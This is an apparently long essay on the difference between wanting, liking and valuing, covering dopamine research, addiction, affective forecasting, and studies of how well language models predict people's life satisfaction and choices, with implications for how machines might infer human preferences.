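Raising dopamine increases pursuit but, again, doesn't affect pleasure. Electrical stimulation that promotes dopamine release made rats eat eagerly but didn't make them lick their lips more. In another experiment, researchers injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which kept dopamine high for about an hour. The rats' effort surged only when the reward cue came on, and it fell away within a minute or so after the cue stopped. Wanting therefore depends on dopamine and the cue together, which is one reason current wanting is a poor guide to what an animal or a person will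 want an hour later.

Liking comes from much smaller sites, which Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Injecting a hotspot with tiny amounts of opioids or endocannabinoids, brain chemicals that act like heroin and cannabis, can double or triple the rat's positive reactions to sweetness, but injecting dopamine can't. Outside the hotspot, the same opioid or endocannabinoid may increase wanting without increasing liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* recently reported another site.

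In one of these experiments, researchers used laser light to stimulate a rat's amygdala, an area that can recruit the wanting system, whenever the rat came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Ordinary rats avoid the rod after a touch or two, but the stimulated rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge take this as proof of principle that an animal can want something it doesn't like at all. For people, they claim only that it may happen in a few extreme cases of addiction.

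### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge applied the distinction between wanting and liking to addiction in 1993. Their theory says that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of a vulnerable person overreact to drugs and drug cues, and that this change, called sensitization, can last for years. Since dopamine drives wanting but not liking, the person increasingly wants the drug without enjoying it more. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. The theory isn't meant to explain all drug use. Only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and many people take drugs because they enjoy them or want to fit in.

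Critics objected that addicts often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge reply that their theory requires only that wanting grow more than liking, not that liking fall. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking falling. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it "remained high and stable".

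A laboratory study of cocaine users separated wanting from liking more sharply. The users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too low to produce conscious pleasure or any measurable effect on the heart. They said that both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often and insisted afterwards that they had tried both equally. The study shows pursuit without conscious pleasure, but it can't rule out unconscious liking, which Berridge's own account allows.

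The best human evidence may come from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Untreated patients can be apathetic about food and still rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Some treatments stimulate dopamine receptors directly, which makes them close to a natural experiment on wanting. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Berridge reports that these compulsions typically decline when doctors reduce the dose, and that the patients don't seem to get more pleasure from what they pursue.

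Opponent-process theorists say that addicts mainly take drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal, and habit theorists say that drug-taking becomes automatic. Robinson and Berridge answer that people relapse even when they aren't in distress, and that an addict who has to find money and a dealer every day is solving new problems, which habits can't do. Both replies seem fair. The rival theories may still be right about many addicts, but under either theory, what an addict does isn't a reliable measure of what he enjoys.

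### What brain stimulation shows

Doctors have occasionally put electrodes into the reward systems of human patients, and some psychiatric patients repeatedly pressed a button to stimulate themselves. Berridge suspects that the electrodes mostly produced wanting, rather than the pleasure that the button-pressing suggests, because the stimulation also gave patients sudden urges to drink or have sex. In one of two later cases he adds, a woman began talking without pause when doctors switched on her electrode. With further stimulation she tried to embrace and kiss people, and the neurologists who published the case described her as in love with two neurologists. In the other, a man in Cologne suddenly remarked that he had never visited the cathedral, and went the next day.

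These cases establish very little, because a person who felt wonderful might also press the button, embrace the people around her or plan an outing. The behaviour fits a surge of pleasure about as well as a surge of wanting. The patients were also few and ill. The cases are compatible with the theory, but the argument for it has to depend on the evidence from the rats and the Parkinson's patients.

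### Music and the limits of the split

In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) tested whether dopamine affects how much people enjoy music. Over three sessions, 27 healthy volunteers each took three treatments: levodopa, which raises dopamine; risperidone, which blocks it; and a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both the pleasure of the music and the motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both, which is evidence against the view that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure. A summary from ICREA, a Catalan research institution, presents this as a challenge to the animal findings and suggests that dopamine may do something different or additional in people, especially with abstract pleasures such as music.

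The evidence linking opioids to liking is also mixed. In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, volunteers who took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, had weaker emotional responses to music. The theory would predict this if opioids produce liking, but the drug weakened negative emotions as well as positive ones. Putkinen (2024) reports that two later drug studies failed to find the effect on pleasure. Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025), in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, describe the opioid system as serving motivation as well as pleasure, so opioid activity can't be equated with liking any more than dopamine activity can be equated with pleasure. Berridge would agree on this point, since his own injection experiments show that an opioid's effect depends on where in the brain it acts.

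Robinson and Berridge don't discuss the music experiment in their review, where they say there is now a consensus that dopamine's chief role in reward is wanting. They could reply by citing the rest of the human evidence. In studies of food, cocaine and heroin, suppressing dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted more but not of how much they liked what they had. Levodopa didn't raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure either. Berridge also points out that many rewards release dopamine because they are pleasant, so finding dopamine during a pleasure doesn't show that it caused the pleasure.

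That last point doesn't apply to the music experiment, which changed dopamine and then measured the pleasure. A better reply might be that enjoying music involves much anticipation. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a literature review, describes dopamine release in one region mainly while people wait for the music and in another while they hear it. If part of the pleasure of a song is wanting to hear the next phrase, a drug that strengthens that wanting could raise the pleasure rating. But accepting this reply would mean conceding that wanting and liking are mixed together in some of the things people most enjoy, or at least in what they say about them.

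The experiment was small, and Ferreri told PsyPost that it doesn't show that taking dopamine will increase your musical pleasure. The case for a split between wanting and liking also relies heavily on rodent experiments. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* explains that these experiments identify the causes of pleasure, while human studies mostly show which brain regions respond to it. The split looks solid for sweet tastes and addictive drugs, but much less certain for music, friendship or a good book. Still, the evidence about drugs is enough to show that how strongly people pursue something can differ greatly from how much they enjoy it.

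### The third thing

A person can endorse a goal without craving it or enjoying it. Berridge's cognitive kind of wanting covers this case, but the pair "wanting and liking" doesn't. The blog post *Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors* (Alexander, 2011) adds "approving", which applies to thoughts that fit a person's picture of who they are. Scott Alexander gives examples of all eight combinations of the three. He enjoys reading non-fiction and approves of it, for example, but can rarely bring himself to start. He approves of working in a soup kitchen but neither wants nor likes it. These examples come from introspection, so they show that the three concepts are distinct, not that the brain has three systems. "Valuing" is a better word here than "approving", because what matters is judging, on reflection, that something is worth having or doing.

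Take an invented drinker who has decided to stop.

| | Wanting | Liking | Valuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first years of drinking | Mild, mostly at parties | High | She sees no harm in it |
| Ten years later, still drinking | Strong whenever she sees a bottle | Still high | She wishes she could stop |
| Three months sober, passing her old bar | A sudden, strong pull | None, since she isn't drinking | She wants to stay sober |
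| At a support meeting that evening | Hardly any | Low, because the meeting is dull | She thinks it the most useful hour of her week |

Her wanting rises while her liking stays the same, as in the ten-year study. Neither column shows her decision to stop. Her values are hardest to infer from her feelings in the meeting row, because she doesn't crave or enjoy the meeting but would still be sorry to lose it.

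Valuing is also the notion closest to a preference about the state of the world, such as the parent's preference that the distant child be well. Wanting is different because it responds to cues, and a forged envelope on the doormat exerts the same pull as a genuine one. Vivid imagination can trigger wanting in people without any physical cue, but the pull then depends on what the parent pictures, not on what has happened to the child.

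A person's account of what she values can also be unreliable. Her doctor's presence may be the reason the drinker says she wants to stop. Berridge cites evidence that people asked to explain their choices sometimes construct false explanations, and the same may be true when they explain their goals. Robinson and Berridge also argue that a compulsion of this sort distorts people's choices rather than making them act against those choices, so at the door of the bar she may sincerely conclude that one drink would be fine. Calling her sober judgment the considered one means favoring what she thinks when the urge to drink is weak and she has the consequences in mind.

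Steven Byrnes, who writes about making AI systems safe, doubts that endorsed desires are as separate from urges as they feel. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces the intuition that endorsed desires come from "a fundamentally different place" to "Approval Reward", roughly the reward people get from feeling that others approve of them. He may be right about where such desires come from, but the drinker would still endorse her wish to stop, and a machine that ignored it because it began as a hope of being admired would serve her badly.

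### What a machine would learn from each

IEAI (2026), a university research brief, notes that methods for aligning AI with human values draw on revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, although people's actions may not reflect their actual desires. The cocaine users show how misleading such inferences can be. A machine that counted their presses would report a clear preference for one button, even though the users would have said that both were worthless. Clicks are more like those presses than like a decision to buy a house, because they are quick, take almost no effort and respond to a cue on the screen. A machine that learns from clicks and continued pursuit will therefore mostly learn wanting.

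A satisfaction predictor trained on ratings of pleasure would learn what a person likes, though ratings collected afterwards would include the memory errors found in the cold-water experiment. This would be an improvement for someone who compulsively checks a phone and gets nothing from it, but it wouldn't help the drinker. She still likes alcohol in her tenth year of drinking, so the predictor would recommend another drink and advise her to skip the meeting.

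The obvious remedy is to collect all three signals. *Acknowledging human preference types to support value*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes reading liking from faces and wanting from behaviour, and asking people directly what they approve of. Each signal becomes a score for every situation, and a formula combines the scores. One of the post's suggestions, writing L, W and A for liking, wanting and approving, is

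R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²,

which penalises a situation heavily for doing very badly on any one of them. Consider a dieter who is offered cake, with invented scores. Eating it gets L = 80, W = 80 and A = −50, so R = −400 − 400 − 22,500 = −23,300. Refusing gets L = −10, W = −20 and A = 60, so R = −12,100 − 14,400 − 1,600 = −28,100. The machine serves the cake. If his disapproval of eating it had scored −80 instead, R for eating would be −33,200 and the machine would take the cake away. Nothing in the dieter's brain says whether −50 or −80 is the right number, or whether the three scores should share a scale at all.

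The post acknowledges that the formula matters. In its dieting example, two of the three rules favour eating the sugar, and the other favours never seeing it. It suggests asking people how they would like their preferences combined. This is sensible, but it makes approving decisive, since people express what they approve of when they answer a question about how they want to be treated. Alexander made a similar point in 2011. He wrote that if powerful machines act on typed commands, the side of us that approves will win, because typing takes so little effort that cravings hardly get a chance to interfere. His claim about typing may be wrong, since people also type to satisfy cravings, for example when they order food online late at night.

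The problem may lie in asking for a single ranking. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that utility functions and preference orderings struggle to distinguish values from other signals. A ranking fitted to the drinker's purchases puts alcohol near the top and cannot record that she wishes it weren't there. I think the best idea in the LessWrong post is a more modest one. It proposes treating a conflict between the signals as a sign that one of them may be wrong, and asking the person. The drinker's answer would then depend a good deal on whether the machine asked her outside the bar or the next morning.

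## How accurately people and machines predict feelings and choices

Asking people what they want is most useful when they can predict how an outcome would make them feel. If they are bad at this, a machine with records of how thousands of other people felt might predict a person's feelings better than the person can, and it could be reasonable to trust its forecast over the person's own. Psychologists have tested people's forecasts for decades, while tests of machines are recent.

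### How people forecast their own feelings

People often overestimate how much an event will affect them. Psychologists call this the impact bias, a term associated with Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023) cite earlier research finding that people expect to suffer for longer after a break-up than they do, and expect more happiness from a higher income or a holiday than they get.

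The bias arises partly because people imagining an event focus on its central features and overlook other details that will also take up their attention. Someone picturing a trip to the beach, for example, may think of the sunset but not the sunburn or the wet, sandy clothes. Another cause is that people fail to foresee how quickly they will get used to what happens.

Linda Levine, who co-wrote the paper, and others have argued that part of the bias comes from how researchers ask the questions. In a common method, people forecast how they will feel "in general" after an event, and then report how they feel in general once it has happened. People think about the event when they answer the first question, but may be thinking about work or lunch when they answer the second. In a meta-analysis and several experiments, Levine and her colleagues found that people were more accurate when they forecast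 how intense their feelings about the event itself would be.

Carlson and colleagues tested this on 178 medical students in California who were about to learn which hospital programme would train them. The students forecast how happy they would be, on an evening the following week, if they got their first choice, their second and so on. When that week came, they reported how they felt. They forecast the intensity of their happiness more accurately than how often they would feel it or how long it would last. Voters in a presidential election showed the same pattern. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the duration question covered how much of the day the students would spend in a happy mood for any reason, and so resembled the "in general" questions that Levine had criticised.

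Question wording can't explain all of the bias, because people sometimes mispredict the intensity of their feelings too. *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study in which people generally expected to feel more intensely about the result than they did. Trump supporters with especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden instead underestimated how intensely they would feel.

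Predicting intensity accurately may also be less useful than it seems. Participants in the four studies by Carlson and colleagues said they relied on intensity more than on frequency or duration when making decisions, such as which universities to apply to. Carlson and colleagues count this in favour of human forecasting, since people seem to rely on the forecasts they make best. But they also cite evidence that life satisfaction depends more on how often people feel happy than on how intensely. A student could correctly predict how thrilled she would be to get her first choice and still be unhappy in the programme on most days.

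People do not always recover quickly. *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, by Stavrova (2026) and three colleagues, describes a survey of 623 Americans, who were questioned seven times between three weeks before the election and sixteen weeks after it. Democratic supporters reported lower well-being, less optimism and less trust in institutions after the results came in. Republican supporters changed in the opposite direction. Some of these changes lasted up to four months. Earlier studies of elections in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had found no significant change in the happiness or life satisfaction of either side.

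A Democrat who expected months of gloom may therefore have been right in 2024, while a voter with the same expectation in one of those other elections was probably wrong. A machine couldn't correct human forecasts by reducing them all by the same amount. Lasting changes like these are also a reason to test forecasts of more than mood. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) covers both emotional reactions and changes in enduring traits.

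People know some things about themselves that an outside predictor would have to learn. According to *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, people low in extraversion and high in neuroticism expected more unpleasant reactions than others did to events such as Valentine's Day and football games, and their actual reactions were more unpleasant.

### Learning from a stranger

The best precedent for an outside predictor is a pair of experiments in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009). In one, undergraduate women each predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute "speed date" with a male student, then went on the date. Time magazine reports that some women predicted from the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his height, home town and favourite film, while others predicted only from another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of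 how much she had enjoyed a speed date with the same man.

The women who saw only the stranger's rating made more accurate predictions. The same was true in the other experiment, in which students predicted how they would react to an evaluation by their peers. The abstract reports 25 participants for the speed dates and 88 for the evaluations. *Time* says that 33 women took part in the speed dates, perhaps because some only supplied ratings. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the advantage of asking a stranger at 30 to 60 per cent, but its example is an eight-day cruise, which is very different from a five-minute date.

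The experiments compared two kinds of information, not two forecasters. The woman with the stranger's rating still made the prediction herself, and she could adjust it for what she knew about her own tastes. But the rating was all she knew about the date, so somebody else with the same number could probably have predicted her enjoyment nearly as well. The rating probably helped because a person who has been through an event reports the effect of everything in it, including the parts that nobody thinks to imagine.

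The method is limited because strangers' ratings don't capture what is peculiar to one person's reaction. In a simple model, a woman's enjoyment of a date is s + d, where s is how much women in general enjoy meeting this man and d is how far her own reaction departs from that. If s and d vary by the same amount and one woman's d is unrelated to another's, two women's ratings of the same man correlate at 0.5, so one stranger's rating accounts for a quarter of the variation in another woman's enjoyment. The average of many strangers' ratings comes close to s, which accounts for half. Adding more strangers doesn't help predict the other half, which comes from d.

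Friends' and strangers' reports were equally useful, although people believed friends' reports were more useful, according to the final report on a National Science Foundation grant to Harvard. Friends tend to have similar tastes, so a friend's report might be expected to capture some of d. Since friends' reports had no advantage, most of the useful information about the events in those tests was probably in s. This may not be true of an opera or a religious retreat.

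People are reluctant to trust strangers' reports. Both the participants and independent judges wrongly thought that information about the event would produce better predictions, and the researchers found the same reluctance in a Korean sample. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* quotes Gilbert's explanation that people find it hard to believe a neighbour's experience could be more informative than "our own best guess". If so, a person's confidence that she knows better than a machine isn't much evidence that she does.

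### Language models and life satisfaction

A language model can draw on what many strangers have written about their lives. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could predict life satisfaction. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), the researchers took the World Values Survey answers of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries and turned them into short profiles, covering details such as age, income, health, country and how free they felt. Each model used these profiles to estimate how satisfied each person was with life, from 0 to 10.

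The four models all date from 2024 or early 2025: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Their estimates were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Ordinary regressions, simple statistical formulas fitted to the same survey, were off by 1.37. The worst model's average error was 0.43 points larger than the regressions', and the paper compares a difference of about 0.4 to the effect of unemployment or marriage.

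The comparison favoured the regressions, which the researchers fitted to the life-satisfaction answers of 80 per cent of the sample, about 51,000 people, and tested on the rest. The language models saw none of those answers. The result therefore shows that training on general text was a poor substitute for asking people, but it doesn't show how well a language model could do after training on the answers.

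The models gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom, and most gave too much to education, which has little connection with life satisfaction after accounting for income and similar factors. They also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjusting for people's individual circumstances, the real differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, but the models' estimates mostly fell between −0.5 and +0.5. The models overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe and underestimated it in Mexico and Colombia. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which probably supply less of the text that models learn from.

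All the methods, including the regressions, were least accurate for the people who most need something to change, those who rated their lives at 4 or below.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were following associations between words, and tested this in a preregistered experiment. They invented research papers about absurd habits. In one version, the papers linked listening to unicorn voices with higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with lower satisfaction. After reading the papers, the models rated the life satisfaction of people with those habits and of people whose habits were between those two in meaning, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon.

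GPT, Gemma and Llama changed their ratings gradually along this scale, even though the papers never mentioned the habits in the middle. When the researchers swapped which end was good, the trend reversed. Claude's ratings showed the same tendency, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models rely on surface similarity instead of conceptual understanding. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a person who knew nothing about unicorns except what the papers said might also guess that mythical beings were good for people. It does show how easily a false claim about one thing can affect a model's estimates about another.

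Correct information about one region can also affect predictions for others. When the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is typically lower than elsewhere, its errors for those countries shrank but didn't disappear. Its predictions for people in Latin America and other regions changed too, though the statement wasn't about them.

Even accurate estimates of the satisfaction of people with a certain profile would not be enough for a satisfaction predictor, which has to estimate how a person would feel if something changed. For example, married people may be more satisfied than single people partly because satisfied people are more likely to marry. The difference between the two groups would then overstate how much marriage raises satisfaction.

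### Choosing between lives

More recent evidence concerns choices instead of ratings. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave people pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described a person's work, family, friendships, income and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death in 28 initial stories to produce 21,270 different pairs. About 3,000 Americans made the choices in spring 2025, and the researchers weighted their answers to resemble the adult population. They then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, before publishing any results it could have copied.

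The table shows how well different sources predicted one person's choice. Because people chose each story about equally often, a correlation here is the share of cases in which two choices agree minus the share in which they differ. The model's percentages are calculated from its correlations using this rule.

| What predicts the person's choice | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61 per cent |
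| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 0.33 | About 66 per cent |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | About 68 per cent |
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74 per cent |

GPT-5.4 predicted people better than other people did, but it could do this by picking what most people prefer, without any information about the individual. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer life A to life B. A model that always picks A will be right about those 80 and always wrong about the other 20, which makes it 80 per cent accurate. Two people drawn at random will make the same choice only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time.

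Abdel Haq and colleagues use a slightly more complicated model to separate disagreement between people from each person's own inconsistency. They assume that a person follows her true preference with probability q and otherwise answers at random. Her answers on two occasions then correlate at q². Since the observed correlation is 0.49, q is about 0.70, so people behave as if they answered at random 30 per cent of the time. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 9 per cent when it answers immediately. After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that 80 per cent of people share the majority preference in an average pair, which is the figure used in the example.

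Given these figures, a model that always knew the majority preference could reach a correlation of at most 0.38. This is the product of the share of non-random human answers (0.70), the share of non-random model answers (0.91) and the majority's average lead over the minority (0.80 − 0.20, or 0.59 before rounding). GPT-5.4 reached 0.33 without reasoning. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority preference in 86 per cent of pairs, or 92 per cent when it reasoned first. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be much lower, or as high as 100 per cent.

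The researchers also tried to improve the model's predictions for individuals by telling it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as risk, work and money. Neither made a meaningful difference. The paper suggests that models may not learn how preferences vary with personal characteristics, because much of their training text reveals little about who wrote it.

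More detailed records might do better. Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, turned Dutch government data into written summaries of six million people's lives and used them to train a language model to predict fertility. The model outperformed a simple demographic benchmark. But whether someone has a child is a public fact, and predicting it correctly doesn't show whether they wanted one.

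The last row of the table is the most relevant to the claim that a machine could beat introspection. GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than a stranger did, but not as well as her own answer from four weeks earlier. The comparison slightly favors her, since she may have remembered the pair. It also concerns choices, and people may be worse at predicting their feelings. A direct test would have a person and a machine predict the same future feeling, then compare both predictions with what the person felt. Neither the 64-country study nor the one with life stories did this.

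Newer models may also narrow the gap. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried six other OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o mini, one of the four models in the 64-country study, was worse than GPT-5.4 at revealing people's preferences. The poor results for life satisfaction may therefore be partly due to the models' age and size. A larger model would still have little text from some countries.

### Accuracy and validity

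All of these tests measure accuracy, or how close a prediction comes to the quantity it predicts. Even an accurate prediction is valid for finding out what people value only if that quantity is a good measure of what they value.

A machine that predicts its target less accurately can be the better guide to what people value, so a designer who compares only accuracy may pick the worse machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine's predictions correlate at 0.9 with people's pleasure, and pleasure correlates at only 0.5 with how much they value an outcome. A second machine's predictions correlate at 0.6 with people's informed choices, and those choices correlate at 0.9 with how much they value it. If the prediction errors are unrelated to what people value, we can multiply the correlations, so the first machine's predictions correlate with value at 0.45 and the second's at 0.54.

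People forecast the intensity of their feelings best, so intensity is the easiest feature to build a successful predictor around, even though frequency is more closely related to life satisfaction.

A machine that predicts choices accurately will also predict people's mistakes. In the cold-water experiment, it would score best by predicting that students would pick the more painful trial, which wouldn't help anyone who wanted to avoid that mistake. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether GPT-5.4 identifies people's preferences or reproduces biases that look like preferences. They propose testing models on problems where researchers already know the best choice but people often get it wrong.

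In their own results, reasoning first made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting which story a person would pick, but worse at estimating how much income people would give up for another year of life. When it reasoned, its choices implied that a longer life was worth more than twice as much, relative to income, as people's choices did. When it answered immediately, it overvalued longevity by less than 50 per cent.

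The life stories do have one advantage over questions about satisfaction, because a story can include facts that its subject never learns. Researchers could write one about the parent with the forged letters, and a model might correctly predict that most readers would reject that life.

Checking predictions against what people say afterwards can improve their accuracy without revealing that they lack validity. Suppose a machine predicts that you would be content with the new life the billionaire offered, once the pill had made you want it. You accept, the pill works, and a year later you report that you are content, so the machine's designers record a successful prediction. They will have no record that you wanted to keep your old friends unless somebody asked you before you took the pill.

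## When people choose against their own predicted happiness

A machine that predicts feelings more accurately could help someone who keeps misjudging how things will feel, but it is less useful to someone who already knows which option would make them happier and picks the other one. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested how often people do this. The researchers described pairs of options to 2,699 people in the United States and asked which option would make them happier and which they thought they would choose.

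One scenario offers a choice between two nearly identical jobs. The first pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The second pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about 6 hours of sleep. The researchers wrote 13 such scenarios. Their respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. The wording of the happiness question varied. For example, the researchers asked some people which option would make them more satisfied with life, and others which would make them feel happier in a typical week.

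### Why the researchers asked for a prediction

Suppose a woman takes the $140,000 job and ends up less happy than she would have been in the other one. She may have expected the money to make her happier and been wrong, since people often mispredict their feelings. Or she may have expected to be less happy and taken the job anyway. A researcher who knows only what she chose and how she felt later can't tell which happened.

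Benjamin and colleagues compared her choice with her prediction instead. If she wrongly believes that six hours of sleep is plenty, she will predict more happiness from the better-paid job and be more inclined to choose it. Both answers may be unwise, but the forecasting error alone can't make them differ.

### Which way the answers differed

On average, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The table shows how the disagreements divided in some of the scenarios. The Cornell figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.

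| First option or second option | Sample | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Denver | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | National | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Cornell | 23% | 1% |
| Interesting internship or one that helps a career | Cornell | 35% | 3% |
| Sociable college or highly selective one | Cornell | 22% | 3% |
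| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | Cornell | 12% | 5% |
| Concert or birthday | Cornell | 15% | 7% |
| Concert or duty | Denver | 7% | 12% |
| Apple or orange | Cornell | 3% | 2% |

The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method, because little besides enjoyment should matter there. Only 5 per cent of answers conflicted, in no particular direction. With the internships, 38 per cent conflicted, and nearly all of those students expected to be happier in the interesting internship but chose the other.

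In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, respondents favoured money more when they chose than when they predicted their happiness. Duty had no consistent effect. More students expected to be happier at a concert but chose the duty of attending a birthday than the reverse, while among the Denver patients it was more common to expect greater happiness from doing the duty but choose the concert.

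People who answer both questions may assume that their answers should match or should differ. The researchers therefore asked some respondents only one question. Among these respondents, the share favouring an option differed between the two questions by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 points among people who answered both. So asking people both questions may explain some of the original gap, but probably not most of it.

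People chose the option they expected to make them happiest about five times in six. The match was closest for choices about fruit. But in the four Cornell scenarios that resembled decisions students had listed as the most important they had made, predicted happiness was among the weakest guides to choice.

### What people gave up happiness for

The Cornell students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, romance and physical comfort. Benjamin and colleagues used these answers to test whether anything besides happiness affects choice directly. They write utility as U(H(X), X), where H is the person's own happiness and X stands for the other aspects. For example, your family's happiness can affect your choice through H, because it makes you happier, or directly, because you want your family to be happy even apart from that effect. If people cared only about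 their own happiness, X would have no effect on choice once H was held fixed.

The data clearly rejected this. Holding everything else in the regression fixed, the largest effects were approximately

change in choice = 0.46 × happiness + 0.12 × sense of purpose + 0.08 × control over life + 0.08 × family happiness + 0.06 × social status,

where each term on the right is a change in how strongly the student thinks an option is better in that respect, on a seven-point scale, and choice is on a six-point scale. Happiness counts for far more than anything else. If an internship gets one point worse for happiness and one point better for all four of the others, its appeal falls, because the four add up to only 0.34. If it gets two points better on all four, they add up to 0.68 and its appeal rises.

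Happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices within scenarios, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. But for the internships, the figure rose from 24 to 37 per cent. Aspects that the researchers didn't measure may also matter. The researchers think leaving these out most likely exaggerates the importance of happiness, because things people value for their own sake often make them happier too.

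### Doctors choosing where to train

People might choose differently when the choice is real. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014), the same four economists studied medical students who had just ranked hospital programmes for their residency, the three to seven years of training after medical school. A national system uses these rankings to match students to programmes, and almost no student can gain by misreporting a preference. Students also spend months on the decision and get plenty of advice.

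The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after the deadline for submitting rankings but before the results came out. Each student listed their top four programmes and rated each one for happiness on a typical day, life satisfaction and position on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best possible life. They also rated nine features of each programme, such as prestige and location. About 18 per cent of the students contacted completed the survey, so the sample may not be typical.

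When students expected to be happier at one of two programmes, they had ranked that programme higher 71 per cent of the time. The figure was 77 per cent for predicted life satisfaction and 80 per cent for the ladder. The researchers treat these as upper bounds, because students who had just committed to a ranking may have adjusted their predictions to fit it.

The differences were larger in how students traded one feature against another. The table gives the regression coefficients for four features. Higher numbers mean the feature did more to raise a programme's place in that ranking.

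| Feature | Ranking by choice | Ranking by predicted happiness | Ranking by predicted life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Desirability for partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

If programme A scores 20 points higher than programme B for prestige, out of 100, and 10 points lower for social life, but the two are otherwise alike, the coefficients imply a 58 per cent chance that a student will rank A above B, but only a 42 per cent chance that the student will expect to be happier at A. If A were better on both features, choice and predicted happiness would both favour it. So predicted happiness can often identify the preferred programme and still be a poor measure of how much of one feature students would give up for another. It may mislead most when the options involve a trade-off,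 which is also when people are most likely to want advice.

The features that counted for more in the students' choices than in their predictions of happiness were prestige, career prospects, location and the partner's wishes. Meaning doesn't seem to have drawn them away from happiness. How worthwhile life would seem during the residency had a coefficient of 4.4 for choice and 6.3 for predicted happiness, so it mattered a great deal to their choices but even more to their predictions.

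### Trading off many aspects of life

People might want more than happiness and nine or eleven other things. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), about 4,600 Americans chose between options that differed in many aspects of well-being. Questions about their family's happiness matched their choices more closely than the usual questions about life satisfaction.

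In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected over a million choices about 126 aspects of life, distilled from a list of more than 2,000. Their 3,358 respondents came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and were not representative of the country. Each person rated aspects of their life from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes to those ratings. For example, someone might choose between a few more points for "the happiness of your family" and a few more for "your cultures and traditions being honored", with everything else staying the same.

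One point on an aspect related to family well-being, financial security or health was typically worth 5 to 20 times as much as one point on the average aspect. Children's health was worth 67 times as much, while satisfaction with one's own life was worth only about twice as much. Status signals were in the bottom tenth, even though social status had helped to explain the Cornell students' choices. Perhaps people don't like to admit that they want status. More socially acceptable aspects scored higher, but social acceptability accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation.

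A point may not mean the same thing for children's health as for life satisfaction. The researchers tried other units, including one based on how much people's ratings of each aspect vary, and report largely the same conclusions. The values also depend on what people already have, so a low value for an aspect may mean only that someone has plenty of it.
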